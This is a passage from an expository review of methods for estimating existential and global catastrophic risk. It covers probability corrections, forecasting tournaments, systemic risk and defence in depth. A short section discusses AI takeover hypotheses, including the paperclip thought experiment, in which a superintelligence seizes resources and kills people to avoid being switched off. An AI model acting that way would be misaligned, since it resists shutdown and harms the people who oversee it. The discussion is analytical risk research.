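Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied that much of the reviewed work did not estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe at all. As GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* explains, a catastrophe counts as existential only if its severity passes some threshold. The probability is therefore a product:

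P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(the event is severe enough)

If a nuclear war had a 30% chance of happening this century and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it did, the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century would be 3%. Most of the studies had estimated only the chance of war. Estimating the chance that a war would end civilisation also requires research on how survivors would cope.

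Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results were the hardest to use, and concluded that there are no shortcuts. But he thought people often do not need to quantify a risk. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. They added that "existential catastrophe" can be partly a value judgement, and that a figure suitable for one context may not suit another. Baum's point about severity matters more for ranking risks, because a funder who compares the chance of a nuclear war with the chance of extinction from AI is comparing outcomes that may differ in severity.

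### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some risks come with a careful calculation and a reassuringly tiny result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

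10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The correction matters only for very small probabilities, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no important difference.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases.

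The flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was flawed. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

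### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had similarly feared that an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

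Physicists had answered the earlier fear by pointing to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout space for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

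In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even in a universe where planets often collapse, every observer would be living on one that had not. They corrected for this with evidence about when planets formed, and found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

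1. Several theories imply that any black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Otherwise cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. Known physics suggests that stable black holes could not lose their charge in this way.
3. If they did both survive and lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

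Ord and colleagues praised this design, because a single mistake would not sink the whole case. They still thought it fell short. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" argued that even if the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. The paper found no basis for that confidence and called for specialists from outside physics to examine the question before the collider ran.

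The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability is one in a million rather than one in a thousand in the first example, the total falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, close to the report's own figure. The American case suggests that it can be low, since the argument there was flawed and the corrected risk was even smaller than the original estimate. The formula gives a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it does not provide a better one.

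The three authors considered whether their own argument might be flawed. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value, the combined estimate in the first example would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original estimate.

### Ord's estimates

Twelve years later Toby Ord, one of the three, published the field's best-known set of probabilities in *The Precipice*. They are his own judgements, as of 2020, of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

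| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, and environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
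| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

If the dangers are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total, and more than half of that comes from AI. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Changing the AI estimate alone by that factor moves the total to about 12% or 36%, so his total of one in six depends mainly on AI. It is also unclear how much the AI estimate covers, because Ord concentrated on a system that seizes control but also discussed deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence.

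Ord's total of one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, but people often misquote it. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), for example, the minister Andrew Leigh gave one in six as the odds of human extinction.

In a talk in February 2024, Ord said that none of the numbers had moved far enough to need replacing, since he had mostly rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. But Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, described several changes of direction:

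- **Climate change: lower.** Emissions were no longer following the worst pathway. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which made extreme warming less plausible.
- **Nuclear war: higher.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.
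- **Pandemics: mixed.** Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI might help people design dangerous pathogens.
- **AI: mixed.** Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and governments had begun to act, but the largest technology companies were racing each other.

Only some of these changes altered the danger itself. Lower emissions made the world safer, whereas the narrower range for warming meant that earlier estimates had overstated the danger. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded that July, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world. This does not update the 1 in 10 estimate, because it concerns when the technology will arrive rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster.

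### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's judgement is hard to check, and surveys rarely give people a reason to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address both problems in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

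Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over months or a few years. They forecast alone at first, then in teams drawn from their own group, and then in mixed teams. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would say.

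The median probabilities of extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, were:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 9% and 20%. The groups were therefore much closer on the probability of such a catastrophe than on the probability of human extinction.

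Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. That is discouraging for structured elicitation, since the participants had time, money and access to each other's reasoning. Experts may worry more because they know more, or because people who worry about a danger choose to study it. The superforecasters' record does not settle which group to trust, since such forecasters, as Beard and colleagues had noted, become much less accurate when predicting events more than a year ahead.

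In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts that had come due and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is only a weak reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figure for AI, because participants who did better on the short-term questions were not systematically more or less worried about extinction, and faster progress does not by itself show that AI will kill everyone.

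### Which hazards could cause extinction

Asking how a hazard could kill everyone is more informative than looking at the totals. *Extinction of the human species* reviews the main candidates, and the evidence is best for natural ones. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and put the chance of an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from all natural hazards together is below 1 in 870,000, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. Baum objected that early humans did not depend on fragile global systems.

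Several familiar dangers, including natural pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, could kill enormous numbers of people but have no obvious route to extinction. According to the review, there is no known credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Ord and William MacAskill judge the direct risk from climate change to be very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that scientists have hardly explored the worst cases.

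Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered diseases. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie called it extremely unlikely, though possible, that such diseases would cause extinction, while Ord put the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 30. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Such bacteria might evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and crops.

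The risk estimates are highest for AI, where some of the evidence is among the least settled. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. Many other leading researchers consider such an outcome very unlikely. The review suggests that technologies not yet invented may be the greatest direct threat, which is plausible but impossible to check.

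It also predicts that combinations of disasters will matter, because a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. These cases are the hardest to quantify, and even several disasters together might leave survivors.

### An order of magnitude, a ranking, or neither

How accurate a probability needs to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses. Insurers and anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis need an accurate figure. Someone setting priorities may need to know only which of two risks is more likely. People who want to work together may need even less, such as an upper or lower limit they can all accept.

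Asteroid impacts are the clearest case where the evidence supports an order-of-magnitude estimate, though it supports estimates of the probability of an impact more than estimates of its consequences. The evidence on AI does not support an order-of-magnitude estimate. The tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, which covers more than extinction, is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure.

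A coarse ranking is easier to defend. Ord and both groups in the tournament ranked AI above nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, with most of the risk coming from new technology. That total is not independent support for Ord's similar estimate of one in six, because all three men worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

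Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about the ranking of risks below first place. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while specialists gave pathogens the higher median estimate. By the standard 80,000 Hours uses, a funder should be confident only in differences of about a hundredfold, and the two groups' estimates for pathogens alone differed by that much.

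An estimate too imprecise for ranking risks can still be a reason to act. Anthony Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and got a range of 0.001% to 7% a year. Rowe and Beard argue that a danger that might be as high as 7% a year deserves attention until someone can show that it is lower, though officials may take such a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything.

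## From 2014: studying how connected systems fail

A fault tree for accidental nuclear war ends with the missile launch. Researchers who take the systems approach study whether civilisation would survive the war, which depends on harvests, trade, electricity and government, and on whether a failure in one of them brings down the others. *The Limits to Growth* modelled the world as one connected system in 1972, but specialists in existential risk did little work of this kind until about 2014.

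### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 the environmental scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries", limits on how far people can safely disturb natural processes such as the climate and the cycling of phosphorus. Beyond some threshold, a disturbed process could push the whole Earth into a different and more dangerous state. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, so Rockström's group set each boundary a safe distance short of its threshold.

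Researchers studying planetary boundaries and those studying catastrophic risk had similar worries, but *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, which compares the two literatures, notes that the two groups tend not to engage with each other. In *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2014), Seth Baum recalls that he began to combine the two fields in 2012 while visiting Itsuki Handoh at a research institute in Kyoto.

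Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, found both literatures vague about the harm to people. Rockström's group called crossing a threshold unacceptable for humanity, but the thresholds describe nature. Researchers on catastrophic risk wrote about large losses of human wellbeing without specifying how large. Baum and Handoh therefore proposed a boundary for humanity, defining a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani find this definition more meaningful than a fixed death toll but note that it omits long-term effects.

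Baum and Handoh also replaced the single safe limit with probabilities. Suppose that the threshold for some pollutant lies between 10 and 20 units, with every value in between equally likely. Someone who follows the boundary keeps pollution below 10. If pollution has already reached 13, there is a 30% chance that it has passed the threshold, and cutting it to 12 lowers that chance to 20%. The risk to humanity is then

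P(catastrophe for humanity) = P(crossing the natural threshold) × P(catastrophe for humanity if crossed)

If the second probability is 5%, the risk is 1.5% at 13 units and 1% at 12.

Their example was phosphorus, which farmers use as fertiliser. They concluded that disrupting its cycle could greatly harm nature but might not be a catastrophe for humanity. The chance that a disruption leads to a human catastrophe can therefore matter as much as the chance of the disruption itself. Ecologists alone cannot estimate the chance of catastrophe, because it depends on how farmers, traders and governments would cope.

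### Slow and untidy risks

Karin Kuhlemann, then at University College London, argued in *Complexity, Creeping Normalcy and Conceit* (2018) that the field favoured "sexy" risks, which make good stories. These risks begin suddenly, usually involve some technology, and fit within one academic discipline. "Unsexy" risks build up gradually from the ordinary behaviour of billions of people, and no single discipline covers them. "Creeping normalcy" is people's habit of getting used to each small deterioration, so that no particular year seems alarming enough to prompt action.

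Kuhlemann's main example was overpopulation, which is a weak choice for the long run because the demographic models Thorstad cites allow a significant chance that the population will eventually fall below one billion. But the argument also applies to climate change and the loss of species. The field's usual methods handle slow risks poorly, because a fault tree starts from a failure and forecasting requires an event with a date. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) cite Kuhlemann in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* when they concede that their framework, which starts from hazards that may or may not occur, is hard to apply to slow-moving ones.

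### Following one laboratory accident

Avin and colleagues, who sort catastrophes by critical systems, spread and failures of prevention, count a system as critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The 2024 reprint of Avin and colleagues lists the groups within each dimension:

- **Critical systems:** physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological.
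- **Spread:** natural processes that act worldwide, human-made networks, and replicators (things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms).
- **Failures of prevention and mitigation:** individual, interpersonal, institutional, and beyond any one institution.

One scenario in this research is a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident. A technician catches a modified influenza virus and takes it home. The virus first damages an anatomical system, the lungs. If enough nurses and lorry drivers fall ill, it also damages sociotechnological systems such as health care and food supply. These systems keep the population at its present size, so losing them could do more harm than the infection itself.

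Unlike a poisonous chemical spilled in a laboratory, a virus that escapes from one can spread by copying itself, and it spreads quickly because infected people travel by plane.

Several failures could have contributed to the accident. The technician may have misjudged the danger. The laboratory may have had too few staff, or rewarded them for working quickly. Perhaps no national or international body checked that it followed the rules. A pandemic could also begin on a farm because a government had spent too little on animal health, then spread in the same way and damage the same systems. Better laboratory inspections would not prevent that pandemic, but a stockpile of masks would help in both cases.

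Avin and colleagues also use the scheme to look for dangers that nobody has studied. It has seven groups of systems, three of spread mechanisms and four of failures, which makes 84 combinations even without dividing the groups further. Most are probably harmless or impossible, and the researchers accept that even a complete search would not rule out surprises.

The published tables cover only the first two dimensions. They leave out the failures because including them would split each scenario into many smaller ones, as it does with the pandemic. The omission is understandable, but officials can do more about the failures than about the rest of the scheme.

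### When a modest hazard is enough

Liu and colleagues largely accept Bostrom's classes of disaster, which all describe how the future ends, but they object that researchers had studied only a narrow range of routes to those endings. A sufficiently large hazard can destroy humanity, but a series of smaller problems might also do so, more slowly. Liu and colleagues call these slower endings "boring apocalypses".

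Solar storms show how a risk can grow while the hazard stays the same. A large one in 1859 disrupted telegraph lines and did little other damage. A storm of that size today would affect power grids, satellites and everything that depends on them. Exposure has grown because there are many more systems for a storm to affect, and vulnerability has grown because people can do so little without electricity. In the equation risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure, if the last two factors each become ten times larger, a hazard a hundredth of the size produces the same risk.

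Few people expect a solar storm to end civilisation, and the equation can't be used to determine whether one could, because its factors have no units. Anyone calling the risk existential would still have to show that the damage would be permanent.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. The examples here are illustrations:

| Kind | Why it exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
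| Ontological | It comes with being human, or with humanity's place in space and time | Everyone needs food, and everyone lives on one planet |
| Passive | Nobody acted | A country has no spare transformers for its power grid |
| Active | Somebody acted, but badly or too little | A subsidy leads farmers to grow a single crop |
| Intentional | Somebody created it on purpose | Nuclear rivals agree to limit missile defences so that each can deter the other |

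Sorting vulnerabilities this way matters for policy because a government can correct a bad subsidy by itself, but it would be reckless to remove an intentional vulnerability without considering why rivals had agreed to it.

Their main example of a remedy that creates new weaknesses is surveillance with AI. It might help police catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It could also reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which might tempt a rival to strike first. Judging surveillance only by its effect on pandemics would miss both problems.

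Liu and colleagues also worry about remedies that seem to solve the whole problem. If politicians can announce a programme to make vaccines faster, they may feel they have dealt with pandemics and avoid the slower work of repairing public trust or international cooperation. Liu and colleagues do not oppose such programmes, and call some technical solutions indispensable.

### Three layers of defence

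Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, turned the study of failures into a calculation. They divided humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Humanity dies out only if all three fail:

P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails) × P(resilience fails)

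Suppose that for an engineered virus these chances are 10%, 20% and 5%. The product is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of them halves the total:

- Better prevention: 5% × 20% × 5% = 0.05%
- Better response: 10% × 10% × 5% = 0.05%
- Better resilience: 10% × 20% × 2.5% = 0.05%

The paper concludes that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers. If a society spends everything on prevention, further improvements to prevention will eventually become expensive, while it could still cheaply halve the chance that each of the other two layers fails.

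Halving any layer's chance of failure halves the total risk, but cutting that chance by a fixed number of percentage points helps most where it is already lowest. Taking 2.5 points off the 5% chance that resilience fails halves the total, while taking 2.5 points off the 20% chance that response fails reduces it by only an eighth. If each point costs the same, money therefore reduces risk most when spent on the layer that already works best.

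The multiplication is correct only if each chance assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. People who estimate the layers separately can go badly wrong, because one cause may weaken all three. Suppose that the world spends 90% of its time in normal conditions and 10% in a severe political crisis, when governments hide outbreaks and refuse to share medicines:

| | Normal conditions | Crisis | Average |
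|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Response fails | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Resilience fails | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| All three fail | 0.015% | 11.4% | 1.16% |

Each layer's average chance of failure is the same as before, but the chance that all three fail is almost twelve times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the crisis periods. In the most extreme case, where resilience fails only when the other two layers have also failed, the chance that all three fail would be 5%.

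Halving one layer's chance of failure still halves the total if the improvement works in both conditions. An improvement that works only in normal conditions, such as a vaccine-sharing agreement that governments will abandon in a crisis, barely changes the total. Halving the time spent in crisis reduces the total from 1.16% to 0.59%, without any work on viruses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions like the crisis risk factors, because they weaken the layers even if they could not kill everyone themselves.

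### How the global system produces risk

That example gave no cause for its crisis. Arnscheidt and colleagues try to explain how such conditions arise. They treat the world's economies, governments and infrastructure as a complex adaptive system, one whose parts adjust to each other and together produce behaviour that nobody planned. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because an engineer can predict its behaviour from its parts. Their account has four elements.

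Some hazards, such as asteroids, come from outside the system, but people create others, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, often because they benefit from doing so. According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide humanity has emitted. A company that gave up profitable drilling would lose ground to its competitors, so the market selects for behaviour that harms the system as a whole.

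One analogy for amplification compares the system to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge, and it then rolls into the next valley without further help. Food prices can behave this way. When a harvest fails and prices rise, some governments ban exports to protect their citizens. The bans raise prices elsewhere, which gives other governments a reason to do the same. Beard, Holt and colleagues studied how climate change could contribute to a global catastrophe, including through such indirect effects. Sundaram and Mani describe the worst of these as "global system death spirals", in which repairing the damage takes more energy and resources than a society has left.

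On this account, three trends have made the system more vulnerable. Countries are more closely connected, with the number of air passengers rising from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Food production relies on fewer crops, companies and exporting countries. Most people now depend on technology such as synthetic fertiliser to survive, while the knowledge of how to manage without it is disappearing.

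A **latent risk** is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, there might be no harm while the spraying continued. But if a war stopped it, decades of suppressed warming could arrive very quickly.

Connections between systems can reduce risk as well as increase it. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Trade can similarly protect a country with a poor harvest by letting it buy grain from a country with a good one.

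This is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from a more optimistic theory. Famines have killed far fewer people since the 1960s than before, while trade has grown. That record is consistent with connection making the world safer, but also with connection preventing small disasters while making a huge one possible. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how the system could fail, but they report no new data and don't measure whether it is closer to failing than it was in 1960. They only "suggest" that the dangers of the three trends include more likely and more severe global catastrophes.

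### Screening 302 hazards

The UN's office for reducing disaster risk, UNDRR, maintains a list of hazards for governments to plan around. It does so jointly with the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific bodies around the world. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which of the 302 hazards then on the list, from floods and pesticides to cyberattacks, could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The list had 282 entries by the time of UNDRR and ISC's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025).

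The researchers surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to the UN office and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said yes, so it scored 100%. Flash floods got 38 votes for and 39 against, or 49%. The researchers excluded hazards with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

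| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Gas and fine particles from volcanoes |
| Biological | Pandemics; drug-resistant microbes; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radioactive materials; breakdowns of infrastructure; weaknesses in internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

The briefing's label for these ten hazards, "most reported", is misleading because more people voted for flash floods than for armed conflict. The ranking measures agreement among those who chose to answer, not how likely a hazard is or how many people it could kill.

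The rule of five responses is also lenient. If specialists were evenly divided about a hazard, five picked at random would all say yes about one time in 32, so a few of the 302 hazards could reach full agreement by chance. That may help explain the result for algal blooms, which poison seafood and suffocate fish. The briefing says they could become a major environmental crisis, which is much less severe than a global catastrophe.

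Climate change and AI, two of the dangers that existential risk researchers discuss most, are missing from the ten because they were not on the original list, so the specialists could not vote for them. Respondents pointed this out, and Stauffer and colleagues added both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards.

The more useful result may be the list of features that the hazards share, which include crossing borders, overwhelming emergency services, and eroding the trust that governments need to cooperate. Planning for these features could help against hazards that nobody has listed. But some of the features fit the ten hazards only loosely. Exponential growth, for example, describes a pandemic but not a volcanic eruption. The researchers also recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that would stop a disaster from growing.

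### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

Discussions of existential risk from AI usually centre on one very capable system that escapes control. In a familiar thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, factories and energy because these help with almost any goal, and it kills people because they might switch it off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. It also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

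| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | It can reach almost every part of society | Each harm spreads through particular sectors, and the harms then interact |
| Course | Rapid, with little to slow it down | Gradual, until a trigger causes collapse |
| Suggested safeguard | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Monitoring in many sectors, with shared data |

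Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when the world has several problems, none of which is a catastrophe on its own. Personalised propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals can break into homes and power stations through internet-connected devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and the citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

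Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer believe official information. Hospitals and communications fail. Countries absorbed by their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the years before the attack, the world enters something like the crisis column of the table, and the three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) become more likely to fail together. This is the best argument for taking the accumulative hypothesis seriously, because the smaller harms need only make the world worse at handling a disaster that might have happened anyway.

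The story shows less convincingly that a build-up of small harms is enough. An attack that blacks out three continents is an enormous hazard in its own right, and the reader cannot tell how much of the outcome to blame on the preceding decades. Kasirzadeh replies to critics that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but the stories about paperclips and blackouts don't show how probable either hypothesis is.

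The distinction still has a practical use. Researchers who study present harms from AI, such as surveillance and disinformation, have often worked apart from those who study extinction, and each group has sometimes treated the other as a distraction. If present harms weaken the defences against later catastrophes, work on those harms also helps prevent the catastrophes. How much it helps depends on the harm, and Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social problem caused by AI has existential consequences.

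### Can anyone test these models?

Critics often complain that nobody can check systems research, because the global system has never collapsed and researchers can draw a causal link between almost any two problems. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept much of this. They think nobody can know the full state of the global system, and that people may not even agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

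Kasirzadeh considers a version of the same complaint, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful, and answers that the complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. This is a poor defence on its own, since a model can be as complex as the world and still be wrong. Kasirzadeh also suggests simulating how the harms interact and comparing the simulations with historical data, which is a better answer.

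Researchers can also test parts of a model on smaller disasters. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Stauffer and colleagues recommend studying the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 and Covid-19 to learn how damage spreads. But such cases can support opposite conclusions. The Suez blockage showed that a small accident can disrupt world trade, but also that trade recovers, since the canal reopened within a week.

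Past collapses are more like an existential catastrophe, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island, whose people supposedly cut down too many palms and then ran out of food. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience*, found no genetic sign that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the statistical signals meant to warn of a tipping point have so far worked better on past events than on future ones.

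Agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the leading systems papers come from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Sundaram and Mani, whose review praises the approach, also co-wrote the hazard screening and the paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues. Independent groups working on systemic risk have reached similar views about connection and cascades, but they have mostly studied disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe.

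### From a map to a priority

Avin and colleagues accept that their map alone is not enough to set priorities. Anyone judging a measure that helps against several dangers still has to consider its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each danger.

The map can still change the result of that calculation. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. Suppose that war has a 2% chance of doing this in the coming century, eruptions have a 1% chance, and either would kill the same number of people. If a way to grow food without sunlight halved the deaths, it would save as many lives, on average, as a treaty that cut the chance of such a war by three quarters. A researcher who studied only war would count just two thirds of the lives the food programme would save.

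Arnscheidt and colleagues hope to find "leverage points", where a small intervention has a large effect. They mention access to computing power, which other researchers have proposed as a leverage point for AI because training the most advanced systems takes a great deal of it. But they say nobody has yet drawn up a list of leverage points across all the main dangers. Until someone does, funders will have to identify them themselves.

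Another difficulty is that governments and international bodies mostly deal with one hazard at a time, according to Sundaram and Mani. There is a treaty on biological weapons and an agency for health emergencies, but hardly anyone is responsible for a weakness that several hazards share. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that governments create central risk offices to address such weaknesses. But a new office would add another part to the system, and they admit that attempts to govern complexity can make things worse.

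### Collapse and extinction

Systems researchers often write about catastrophe without distinguishing a disaster that kills a billion people from one that kills everyone. The hazard screening, for example, covered global and existential catastrophes together. Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, and replies that today's civilisation is so connected that a local failure could spread everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would never recover.

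Arnscheidt and colleagues give a better answer based on latent risk. Like Bostrom in 2002, they point out that survivors would have little easily reached coal and oil left to industrialise again, though metals would be easier to find in the ruins of cities. Without modern farming, the population would be far smaller, and it might break up into groups too small to cooperate or to survive another disaster. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction even if it left most of the Earth habitable.

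Sundaram and Mani describe an earlier attempt by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel to set out the whole route to human extinction. In their scenario, the destruction of the world's oil leads to famine and uncontrolled disease. Civilisation then loses its technology, and the remaining people live in separate enclaves. The last few fail to adapt, and natural disasters kill them.

The last step, from collapse to extinction, is the hardest to believe. Suppose 100 enclaves remain and each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The chance would be much higher if one cause, such as a long winter, threatened them all. Separation makes each group weaker, but it also removes the connections that help a collapse spread, which protects each group from the others' diseases and wars.

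Arnscheidt and colleagues agree that extinction remains "a high bar". They avoid the term "existential risk" and use extinction, collapse and global catastrophe instead, which they can define with fewer value judgements. If we accept Parfit's comparison, most of the loss depends on whether any of the enclaves survive and rebuild. Systems researchers have so far studied this question much less than the collapse itself.

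## From 2021: the dispute over whose values and methods should lead

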